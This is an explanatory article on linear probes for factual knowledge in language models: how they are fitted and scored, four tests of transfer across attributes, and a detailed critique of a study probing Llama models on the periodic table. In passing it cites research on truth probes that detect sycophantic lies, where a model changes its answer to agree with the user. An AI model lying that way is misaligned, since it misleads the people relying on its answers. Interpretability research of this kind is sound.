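# Linear probes for factual recall in language models and their transfer across attributes

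## Facts, hidden states and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers contain. Probes are a standard tool for studying factual knowledge in language models. For instance, a researcher might use a probe to test whether the numbers a model computes while processing the word "France" are enough to work out that the capital is Paris.

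Given the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", a competent language model continues with 12. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt might also encode that magnesium is in group 2, the second column of the periodic table, even though the prompt doesn't mention groups. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, tested for this kind of information in Meta's Llama models. They found that linear probes could recover attributes the prompt had not asked for, and that how well they did so varied with depth in the network. Asking for the atomic number may cause the model to retrieve much of what it has stored about magnesium. Alternatively, the internal state may only identify the element, or contain the number 12, and the probe itself may map that to the group.

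Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (magnesium, has atomic number, 12) or (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The entity is what the fact is about, the value is the answer, and the relation links them. An attribute is a property such as atomic number or periodic table group, so asking for an attribute means asking for a relation's value. The terms vary between papers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses subject, relation and object, while *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses "attribute" for the value itself.

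### Layers and token positions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Geva and colleagues give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The GPT-2 model that they studied has 48 layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector:

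h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The update from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer, depends only on the vector at its own position. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position; some papers call it an activation or the residual stream. A six-token prompt in a 48-layer model produces a grid of 6 × 48 hidden states, plus the starting vectors. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the top layer's hidden state at the last position.

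A researcher has to choose a layer and a token position from this grid, and the position matters as much as the layer. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own position. The hidden state at "Men" in "Pietro Mennea" can't reflect the full name, and among the name's tokens only the last one can. Word order also matters. In "Mg's atomic number is", the hidden state at "Mg" can't reflect which attribute is mentioned, because the attribute comes later, whereas in "The atomic number of Mg is" it can.

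Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the entity's last token into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. They describe recall in three steps. Early MLP updates add many related facts to the hidden state at the entity's last token, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention then retrieves the matching value from the entity's position. They observed the last step in about 70% of predictions. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds that information about the relation gathers at the relation's own last token.

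A probe at the entity's last token, before the prompt mentions the attribute, tests what information is available once the model has read the entity's name. A probe at the prompt's last token instead tests what is available after the model has processed a particular question. The two tests can give different results for the same fact.

### The probe and its score

For an attribute with numerical values, the probe is

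ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the predicted value, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. For an attribute with categories, such as metal or non-metal, the probe has one set of weights per category, computes a score for each, and picks the category with the highest score. In both cases the researcher adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

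Lei and Cooper used the first 50 elements and 11 phrasings of each statement-style prompt, which gives 550 hidden states per attribute. A hidden state in a Llama model has thousands of entries, so the formula has more weights than examples. Some choice of w will then almost always reproduce every label exactly, even if the labels are random. A score on the training data is therefore not evidence about the model, and the formula has to be tested on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it.

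Lei and Cooper scored their probes by 5-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test once. If ten of the eleven prompts about magnesium are in the training parts and the other is in the test part, the probe can succeed by recognising magnesium. Keeping all prompts about one element in the same part prevents this.

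For classification the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. For regression it is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the mean of the test values every time scores 0.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a hidden state were a single number and the target were an element's group. The training set is sodium (h = 0, group 1), aluminium (h = 1, group 13) and sulfur (h = 2, group 16); the h values are invented. The mean of h is 1 and the mean group is 10. Least squares, the standard fitting rule, gives

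w = [(−1)(−9) + (0)(3) + (1)(6)] / [1 + 0 + 1] = 7.5

b = 10 − 7.5 × 1 = 2.5

Three held-out elements then test the probe ŷ = 7.5h + 2.5:

| Held-out element | h | True group | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 0.4 | 2 | 5.5 | 12.25 |
| Silicon | 1.0 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Chlorine | 1.8 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 29.25. The true groups have a mean of 11, and their squared deviations from it add up to 81 + 9 + 36 = 126. So R² = 1 − 29.25/126 ≈ 0.77. Although this is fairly high, no prediction rounds to the right group, so the accuracy is zero. One measure can be high while the other is low because R² depends on how close the predictions are, while accuracy counts only those that round to the right group.

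R² can also be negative, which means that the probe did worse than always predicting the test mean. If magnesium and chlorine swapped their h values, the probe would predict 16 for magnesium and 5.5 for chlorine, the squared errors would add up to 344.25, and R² would be about −1.7. Small negative values are common and harmless. A probe that had learned nothing and always predicted 10, the training mean, would score −0.02 here.

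### Why the readout is linear

Researchers were training classifiers on the internals of language-processing systems before the technique was called probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who worked on image recognition. Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. In the image classifier ResNet-50, their probes' error in naming the pictured object fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the top.

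Deeper layers hold the information about the picture in a more usable form. They cannot add information that was missing from their input, because each layer computes its output from that input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the danger only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how much of the information a very simple operation can extract.

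A more powerful probe makes this measurement less clear, because the probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input in full, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They compared probes that labelled words by part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%. On a control task, in which every word had a randomly assigned label, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. The network's slight advantage on the real task may therefore reflect its capacity to memorise. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels, so using a linear probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

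Belinkov reports an argument against simple probes from Pimentel and colleagues, who say that anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the most complex probe available. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, so a low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which two independent on/off features, each on with probability p, share one number. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. The best linear readout of either feature has an R² of 1/2 however rare the features are, because half of the number's variance comes from the other feature. A readout that sets negative values to zero has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rare.

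Much of the confidence in linear probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. If this is true, a linear probe can measure a feature's strength by how far the hidden state extends along that feature's direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are represented linearly, from a weak one, that some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Lei and Cooper found the chemical elements arranged in a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model,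 layer, feature and data for each claim. Changing only the definition of the feature can change the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%.

A high probe score does not establish the linear representation hypothesis. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through an untrained network with random weights. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, although in wide networks a linear function of the two variables explained only about a fifth of the variation in the output. They studied vision models and simulations, but the mathematics applies to any wide network.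 Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, caution that the weights w used to read a feature are different from a direction along which to push a hidden state. The two have the same number of entries and look alike in code, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so finding w does not by itself tell a researcher how to change the feature.

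### Stored, decodable and recalled

It is tempting to summarise a successful probe by saying that the model "knows" the fact. That word covers three different situations.

A fact is stored when the model's weights hold it, whether or not the model is processing anything related. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives the example of the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The association stays in the weights as a standing disposition, and the right input triggers it. Editing the weights gives direct evidence of storage. Meng and colleagues devised an edit to a single MLP layer that can make a model associate the Space Needle with Paris. However, a fact need not be stored in one place. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates facts mainly in the MLPs of GPT-style models but more in the attention modules of Qwen-based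 ones, and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks.

A fact is decodable when a probe can read its value from a hidden state. Whether it is decodable depends on the layer, token position, prompt and type of probe. A value stored in the model may not be decodable at layer 2, for example, if later layers retrieve it. A value can also be decodable without being stored, such as when the prompt states that magnesium is in group 2.

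A model recalls a fact when it gives that fact as an answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show that models can fail to recall facts they have stored. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answered differently worded and reversed questions about it. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The study inferred encoding from the models' answers and did not examine their hidden states.

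If a probe can read magnesium's group (2) from the hidden state at the end of "The atomic number of Mg is", the group is decodable there. To show that the group is stored, researchers must rule out that the probe derived it from the atomic number, 12, or from the element's name. They can test recall by asking the model for the group and checking its answer. Belinkov stresses that researchers fit the probe separately from the model and that its score shows only a correlation, so even a model that answers correctly may not have used the information the probe found.

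## Four ways to test a probe across attributes

Reading magnesium's group from a prompt about its atomic number is one example of transfer across attributes. "Transfer" can refer to any of four tests, and a model can pass one while failing another.

Let s be the source attribute and t the target attribute, whose values are to be predicted. Let h_s and h_t be an entity's hidden states when the prompt asks for s and t, respectively, both taken at the same layer and token position. For example, if s is atomic number and t is group, h_s for magnesium comes from "The atomic number of Mg is" and h_t from "The group of Mg is".

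In test A, the researcher trains a new probe to predict t from h_s. In the example, the probe predicts groups from prompts about atomic numbers. Lei and Cooper (2025) called this misaligned linear probing in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*.

In test B, the researcher trains a probe for t on h_t, applies it unchanged to h_s, and scores it on t. For example, a probe trained to predict an element's group from prompts about groups is tested on whether it can predict the group from prompts about atomic numbers.

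In test C, the researcher trains a probe for s on h_s, applies it unchanged to h_t, and scores it on t. For example, the researcher applies an atomic-number probe to prompts about groups and checks whether its output matches the group. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on attributes such as birth year and population. In cross-evaluation, researchers similarly apply a decoder for one relation to the inputs of another.

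In test D, the researcher compares weights or states directly. One way is to compute the cosine between the weight vectors of two probes, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The other is to fit a linear map that predicts h_t from h_s. Lei and Cooper used both.

Test C shows whether the model puts different answers in the same place. It can't show that a model retrieves attributes nobody asked for, because the prompt asks for the target attribute.

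Tests B and C can use the same predictions. Suppose a researcher applies the group probe to prompts about atomic numbers. Test B compares the probe's output with the true groups, and test C, with the two attributes' roles swapped, compares the same output with the true atomic numbers. Both are worth doing because a probe that fails to predict the group may be predicting the atomic number instead.

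Two precautions apply to all of these tests. The researcher should first check that an ordinary probe for t works when trained and tested on h_t, because otherwise a failure to transfer means little. The researcher should also keep all prompts about one entity, of both kinds, in the same part of the data, as for an ordinary probe.

### Two independent attributes

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model always puts the requested attribute first. Prompts about s give h_s = (s, t), and prompts about t give h_t = (t, s). Four entities cover every combination of s = ±1 and t = ±1, so the attributes are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The last three columns show each probe's prediction for t.

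| Entity | h_s = (s, t) | h_t = (t, s) | True t | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In test A, the probe learns the weights (0, 1), because t is the second number in h_s. It predicts every value correctly, so R² = 1.

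In test B, the probe learns the weights (1, 0), because t is the first number in h_t. But the first number in h_s is s, so the probe outputs s. It is off by 2 for entities 2 and 3, so its squared errors add up to 8. The squared deviations of t from its mean add up to 4, which gives R² = 1 − 8/4 = −1.

In test C, the probe for s also learns the weights (1, 0). The first number in h_t is t, so the probe outputs t when the researcher applies it to h_t, and R² = 1. Any three of the four entities determine these weights exactly, so holding one out doesn't change the scores.

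In this imaginary model, the unrequested attribute is fully available, but in a different place than it would be if requested. Someone who ran only test B might conclude that t was missing, and someone who ran only test C might conclude that s and t had the same encoding, when the probe actually reads a slot for whichever attribute is requested.

The cosine in test D depends on which probes the researcher compares. The probe for s trained on h_s and the probe for t trained on h_t both have weights (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. Two probes for t, one trained on h_s and the other on h_t, have weights (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their cosine is 0. A linear map from h_s to h_t that swaps the two numbers fits perfectly, even though test B fails.

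Real attributes also have different units, which matters for test C. Suppose the slot stores each value as z, the number of standard deviations above or below its attribute's mean. In an invented example, s has mean 25 and standard deviation 14, and t has mean 9 and standard deviation 6. When applied to t, the probe for s predicts 25 + 14z, but the true value is 9 + 6z. The mean squared error is 16² + 8² = 320 against a variance of 36, so R² is about −7.9, although the probe ranks every entity correctly. Takagi and colleagues scored their probes by rank correlation, which ignores differences in scale and offset. A high rank correlation is evidence of a shared direction for "more" and "less", which is a weaker finding than a shared code for the values themselves.

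### Correlated attributes

Now suppose that h_s holds a single number, s, and that s and t are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe for t is

t̂ = 0.8s

Its mean squared error is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36, so test A gives R² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The state contains nothing about t beyond what s implies, although this score could be mistaken for substantial recall of t.

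Fixed probes benefit from the correlation too. Let h_t hold only t. A probe trained there has a weight of 1, so in test B it outputs s when applied to h_s. The mean squared error is 2 − 2(0.8) = 0.4, and R² is 0.6. In test C, R² is 1 because the single stored number is always the requested value. So a model that keeps only the answer to the current question would score 0.64, 0.6 and 1 on the three tests.

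Strong correlations between attributes are common. Among people in Wikidata, birth year and death year have a rank correlation of 0.96. One safeguard is to compute a floor, the score a probe can reach from a simpler input. For test A, the researcher can fit the same kind of probe to the true values of s instead of the hidden states. In this example that probe also scores 0.64, so using the hidden states has not improved the score.

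Another safeguard is the partial correlation, which measures how well the predictions track t after accounting for s:

r(t̂, t | s) = [r(t̂, t) − r(t̂, s) · r(s, t)] / √([1 − r(t̂, s)²] · [1 − r(s, t)²])

Suppose the probe's output is s plus unrelated noise and correlates with s at 0.9. It then correlates with t at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The numerator is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, so the probe's apparent success on t disappears.

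In this form, both safeguards remove only linear relationships. An element's atomic number determines its group exactly, but the group number rises across each row of the periodic table and drops back at the start of the next. If a model represents atomic number as several numbers arranged in a spiral, a linear probe may be able to predict the group from them. The floor then has to use a richer version of s than the atomic number alone.

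The natural floor for test C is the correlation between the two sets of labels, since a probe that kept reading s perfectly would get that score. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this floor in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They estimated how strongly Google's Gemma-3-27B favoured each of several thousand tasks, and trained a probe to predict these scores from its hidden states. They then applied the probe unchanged while the model played other characters, and compared its predictions with each character's own preferences.

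The preferences of an "evil" character had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That is weak, but a probe that still tracked the assistant's preferences would have scored below zero. Across seven characters, including the assistant, transfer was above the floor for all 42 ordered pairs.

### When a fixed probe fails or succeeds

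Neuroscientists have long distinguished between finding information in brain activity and finding it in the same format across contexts. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviewed studies that trained a classifier on brain activity in one cognitive context and tested it in another. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts this approach with ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test trials come from the same set of conditions. It calls a variable "abstract" if a decoder also works in conditions absent from its training data. Test A is like ordinary cross-validation, and test B is like the test for abstraction.

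Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, ran test B on models fine-tuned on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They drew each person's attributes independently, so correlated labels could not help a probe. A probe for a person's job worked about equally well whether they trained it on statements or on questions about jobs. But a job probe trained on statements about jobs failed on the hidden states from statements about birthdays.

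Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the hidden states carry information specific to the attribute in the prompt. The probe may fail because the job is missing from the birthday states, or because it is there in a different place, as in the first worked example. Retraining a job probe on the birthday states would help distinguish between these explanations.

A fixed probe can also fail when another direction would work for both kinds of prompt. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on ordinary truths, such as definitions and empirical facts, scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the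 user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

Adding a third number to the first worked example shows how this can happen. Let h_s = (s, t, 0.1t) and h_t = (t, s, 0.1t). The third number encodes t identically under both prompts, but faintly. Probe training usually favours small weights, so a probe trained on h_t relies almost entirely on the first number and scores an R² of −0.96 on h_s. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt has to use the third number, with a weight of 10, and scores 1 on both. A researcher should therefore try joint training before concluding from test B that two encodings have nothing in common.

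Success needs care as well. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an approximate error rate for a two-class probe trained in one context and tested in another:

error ≈ Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the two classes' average states in the new context, and σ is the spread of the states along the probe's direction. α is the cosine between the directions that separate the classes in the two contexts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the researcher first re-centres the states from the new context.

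Suppose d is 6σ. If the directions match exactly (α = 1), the probe is wrong about 0.1% of the time. At α = 0.37, an angle of 68°, it is wrong about 13% of the time, and at α = 0 its accuracy is at chance. Any positive α gives better-than-chance accuracy, so beating chance in a new context shows that the two encodings overlap, not that they are the same. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports a related problem in analyses of visual cortex activity, where cross-classification produced false positives for invariant representations.

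### Comparing weights and states

One difficulty with computing a cosine instead of running the transfer test is deciding what counts as a high value. Hidden states in the largest Llama 3.1 models that Lei and Cooper studied have 8,192 entries, and cosines between random directions in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.011. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore well outside what chance would produce, even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

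Comparing two directions for the same attribute under different wordings is more informative. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for a different concept, whether a prompt announces that the model is being tested. In ten models, Noël took the difference between the average states for prompts that did and didn't announce a test. Directions from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wording was the same, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

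If probes for atomic number and group also had a cosine of 0.37, the change in wording alone might explain why it wasn't higher. Noël used differences between averages rather than trained probes, which may behave differently, so a study of attributes needs its own comparison between wordings.

Low cosines can also mislead. In the study of characters' preferences, the probes' weights had an average cosine of 0.09, yet each probe's predictions for the other characters correlated with those characters' true preferences at about 0.44 on average. This can happen because hidden states barely vary in many directions, and weights along those directions hardly affect a probe's predictions but count fully towards the cosine.

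Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The weighted cosine predicted how well their truth probes transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. They also report that the ordinary cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which compared truth probes from different tasks. The weighted cosine is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' predictions on the test data, so its success is unsurprising, and computing it comes close to running the transfer test itself.

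If the linear map between states is perfect, so that h_t = Mh_s + c, then applying a probe for t to the mapped state gives w · (Mh_s + c) + b, which is itself a linear probe on h_s. Test A therefore succeeds wherever the ordinary probe for t does. An imperfect map guarantees much less, because both prompts contain the element's name and perhaps the same template, and the map can score well by preserving those shared features while losing the attribute.

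| Test | Train | Apply to and score on | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retrained probe | t from h_s | h_s, scored on t | t is decodable from h_s, or merely correlates with something that is | t may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| B: fixed probe, same attribute | t from h_t | h_s, scored on t | t has at least partly the same encoding under both prompts, or the labels correlate | t may be absent or encoded differently |
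| C: fixed probe, different attribute | s from h_s | h_t, scored on t | Requested values share a slot, and a scale if R² is high, or the labels correlate | Each attribute may still be decodable in its own way |
| D: cosine of weights | Two probes | No predictions | The probes use similar directions | Different weights may give similar predictions |
| D: linear map | h_t from h_s | Held-out h_s, scored on h_t | The two sets of states are linearly related, perhaps only through shared words | t may still be decodable from h_s |

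## Probes retrained on prompts about another attribute

Lei and Cooper's study of the periodic table is a detailed example of test A, in which a researcher trains a new probe to read one attribute from prompts about another. In their February 2025 preprint, they used a single pair of attributes, predicting each element's group from prompts about groups and then from prompts about atomic numbers. Their October 2025 journal article covers five attributes, adds a third kind of prompt, and tests the trends for statistical significance.

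The five attributes are atomic number, atomic mass, group, period (the element's row in the periodic table) and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts the electrons in a bond). The models are Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, where "B" stands for billion weights. The study covers only the first 50 elements because Llama 2 7B sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong. Each attribute has eleven statement-style templates, such as "The atomic number of Al is" and "Al's atomic number is". The probes read the hidden state at the last token.

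The probes are linear support vector regressions. They use the usual probe formula, but choose w and b by minimising

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, |y − ŷ| − ε)

The sum runs over the training examples. Errors smaller than ε add nothing to it, and larger ones add to it in proportion to their size. The first term penalises large weights, and C sets how much the errors matter compared with that penalty. Since there are more weights than examples, many choices of w fit the training data equally well, and the penalty selects the smallest.

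### Three kinds of prompt

Lei and Cooper trained separate probes for the matching, non-matching and no-mention conditions, always with the same target. If the target is magnesium's group, a matching prompt is about the group ("The group of Mg is"), and a non-matching prompt is about another attribute ("The atomic number of Mg is"). In the no-mention condition, the probe reads the state at the element's token before any attribute has appeared, as at "Mg" in "Mg's atomic number is".

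The non-matching prompts used six pairs of attributes chosen to have no direct linear relationship. Atomic number and atomic mass, for example, would have been a poor test because they rise almost in step, so a probe could read one and rescale it to get the other.

On average across attributes, the order of the R² scores changed with depth:

| Depth in the network | Order of average R² |
|---|---|
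| Early layers | No-mention highest |
| Around half depth | Non-matching above no-mention |
| Beyond 60% | Matching, then no-mention, then non-matching |

In the 80-layer 70B model, half depth is layer 40 and 60% depth is layer 48. Probes probably do best early on no-mention prompts because they read the state at the element itself. In the other two conditions they read the state at a later word such as "is", and the model needs some layers to move information about the element to that word.

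From 60% depth to the end, the gap between matching and non-matching prompts widened. Lei and Cooper tested this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of layers:

τ = (pairs where the deeper layer has the larger gap − pairs where it has the smaller gap) / all pairs

If four successive layers had gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10, the gap would grow with depth in five of the six pairs of layers and shrink in one, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Across three models and five attributes, the gap's growth with depth was statistically significant in 14 of 15 tests, with a median τ of 0.77. In a typical test, the deeper layer had the larger gap in nearly 90% of pairs.

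τ measures how consistently the gap grows, and a gap that crept from 0.01 to 0.02 without a setback would score 1. The test also treats layers as independent observations. Each layer's state is the previous one plus an update, so neighbouring layers have similar scores and the p-values are probably too small. Still, the direction was nearly the same for every model and attribute, and the preprint's single pair also showed a late drop. There, the atomic-number prompts predicted group about as well as the group prompts did until the later layers, where they fell behind.

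Lei and Cooper call the middle-layer result "indirect recall". The scores show that the unrequested attribute was decodable, but not that the models recalled it, because the models never had to state it. The scores also don't show that the attribute is encoded the same way under different prompts, because each kind of prompt had its own probe.

### Why non-matching prompts beat no-mention prompts

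Lei and Cooper expected a prompt about the wrong attribute to be misleading, and were surprised that near half depth it worked better than a prompt that mentioned no attribute. They suggest that related attributes interact more strongly at these depths, so asking for one brings up the others.

A simpler explanation is that the non-matching prompts show that the text is about chemistry. The study's prompts use chemical symbols, many of which are ambiguous. Of the first 50, eleven are single letters (H, B, C, N, O, F, P, S, K, V and Y) and four more are English words (He, Be, As and In). At the first word of "In's atomic number is", nothing indicates that "In" means indium, but the words "atomic number" make this clear by the end of the prompt. Mentioning any chemical attribute could therefore raise the score, whether or not the model retrieves one attribute by way of another. The ambiguity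 would matter less if the no-mention prompts began with a phrase like "In the periodic table".

The two conditions also differ in token position, and the model's activations may contain more information about the element by the end of the prompt. A useful control would be to probe the last token of a prompt that mentions chemistry but no attribute, such as "The chemical element Mg is". If probes scored as well there as on the non-matching prompts, the question about another attribute would not explain the improvement.

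Matching and non-matching prompts are easier to compare because they share templates and token position and differ only in the attribute named. The late-layer gap between them is therefore better evidence than the middle-layer crossover that the attribute named in the prompt affects what a linear probe can decode.

### Folds that share elements

How much these scores mean depends on whether the cross-validation kept the eleven prompts about each element in the same fold. Each of the five folds holds 110 of the 550 states. If the states were assigned to folds at random, then for each magnesium prompt in the test fold, about eight of the other ten are in the training data. The article and the preprint specify 5-fold cross-validation but not whether an element's prompts stay together. The overview of their published code, *LLM knowledge representation*, lists the probing scripts but doesn't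 describe the folds.

The risk is greatest in the middle layers. Lei and Cooper used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the 70B model's states for atomic-number prompts. At layer 50, the eleven states for each element formed a tight cluster.

With mixed folds, a probe could succeed just by recognising the element. Even if the clusters were arranged at random and each element's label were a random number, a probe with a light penalty could score an R² close to 1. With whole elements held out, it would score about 0 or slightly below.

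Shared entities inflate scores in other tasks too. For systems that find names in text, *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation* reported gaps of 2–10% in F1, a standard accuracy measure, between names that were in the training data and names that were not. The effect could be larger for the elements, because an element such as magnesium has the same label in all eleven prompts.

Lei and Cooper also trained linear classifiers on matching prompts, treating each group and each period as a category, and the results give some clues about the folds. Accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.7 for period and 0.6 for group, compared with about 1.0 for both at the end of the model.

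The middle-layer figures suggest that whole elements were held out of training. If most of the ten other prompts about magnesium had been in the training data, a classifier should have been able to label a tight cluster almost perfectly, but the accuracy was only 0.6. A strong penalty on the weights could also explain the low accuracy, particularly if the states are less spread out in the middle layers than in the late ones.

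The late figures suggest the opposite. Twenty of the 50 elements, scandium to zinc and yttrium to cadmium, belong to groups with only two members in the dataset. If each fold were a random set of ten whole elements, both members of such a group would land in the same fold 18% of the time, and the classifier would have no training examples of that group. Mainly for this reason, even perfect hidden states would give an average accuracy of only about 0.92.

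Cutting the elements into consecutive blocks of ten avoids that problem, but the first block would contain every element in periods 1 and 2. With that block held out, the training data would include no examples of either period, so period accuracy could not exceed 0.8. An accuracy of about 1.0 on both attributes fits better with mixed folds, or with folds arranged so that each category appears in the training data. The reported accuracies are approximate and the evidence is conflicting, so it remains unclear how the elements were split.

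If the folds were mixed, the middle-layer result is weak. It would show only that a probe can still identify an element when the prompt asks about something else, which is unsurprising when the prompt contains the element's symbol. The late gap would still be a real difference between prompts, since both conditions would have the same advantage, but it might reflect how easily a probe can identify the element rather than what the model has retrieved about it.

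The result is more interesting if whole elements were held out, because a probe trained on 40 elements would then have predicted the attributes of ten that were not in its training data. This is possible only if the arrangement of the states reflects some chemistry. For example, the probe might place strontium in group 2 because strontium's state resembles calcium's. That resemblance could come from a general similarity between the two elements, without a separate representation of the group.

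The sample would also be small, because eleven wordings of a question about magnesium don't independently test whether a probe generalises to new elements. An accuracy of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.02 with 550 independent examples, but 0.07 with 50. With 50, the difference between 0.6 for group and 0.7 for period could easily be due to chance.

A random-label control would resolve the main uncertainty by testing for leakage. The researcher would assign each element one random number, use it as the label for all eleven of that element's prompts, and rerun the probes with the same folds. A high score would show leakage. Assigning a new random number to each prompt would not work, because the score would be near zero even with mixed folds. The article plots a random baseline beside its regression scores for matching prompts but does not specify whether the random labels were assigned per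 element or per prompt.

### Overlap between attributes

Lei and Cooper give two further reasons to think that the middle layers link attributes together. For the first, they took the 70B model's hidden states for one fixed template and reduced each to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. They then fitted linear maps from elements' states under one attribute to their states under another.

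This experiment used one template, so each element has only one state per attribute and no element can appear in more than one fold. R² was high in the early layers, dipped, rose to a second peak in the middle layers and then declined.

They attribute the early scores to wording, since the prompts share a template and differ only in the attribute and the element. A similar objection applies to the middle-layer peak, because both prompts name the same element. The peak shows that the model arranges the elements similarly under the two questions, but a map could produce the same peak without preserving the value of either attribute.

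Lei and Cooper also use this peak to explain why non-matching prompts beat no-mention prompts. But the maps connect states from prompts about two different attributes, and none starts from a no-mention state. To support the explanation, Lei and Cooper would have to show that non-matching states predict matching states better than no-mention states do.

The second reason is the cosine between probe weights, which the preprint plots layer by layer for the 70B model. Lei and Cooper trained a probe for each attribute on prompts about that attribute, then compared the weight vectors of each pair of probes. The cosines were high in the early layers, fell, rose again in the middle and dropped towards the end. As a baseline, they used random vectors with about the same number of dimensions as the model's hidden states. The cosines between these vectors fell within ±0.036 for 99.9% of pairs, and Lei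 and Cooper treated anything outside that range as a meaningful relationship.

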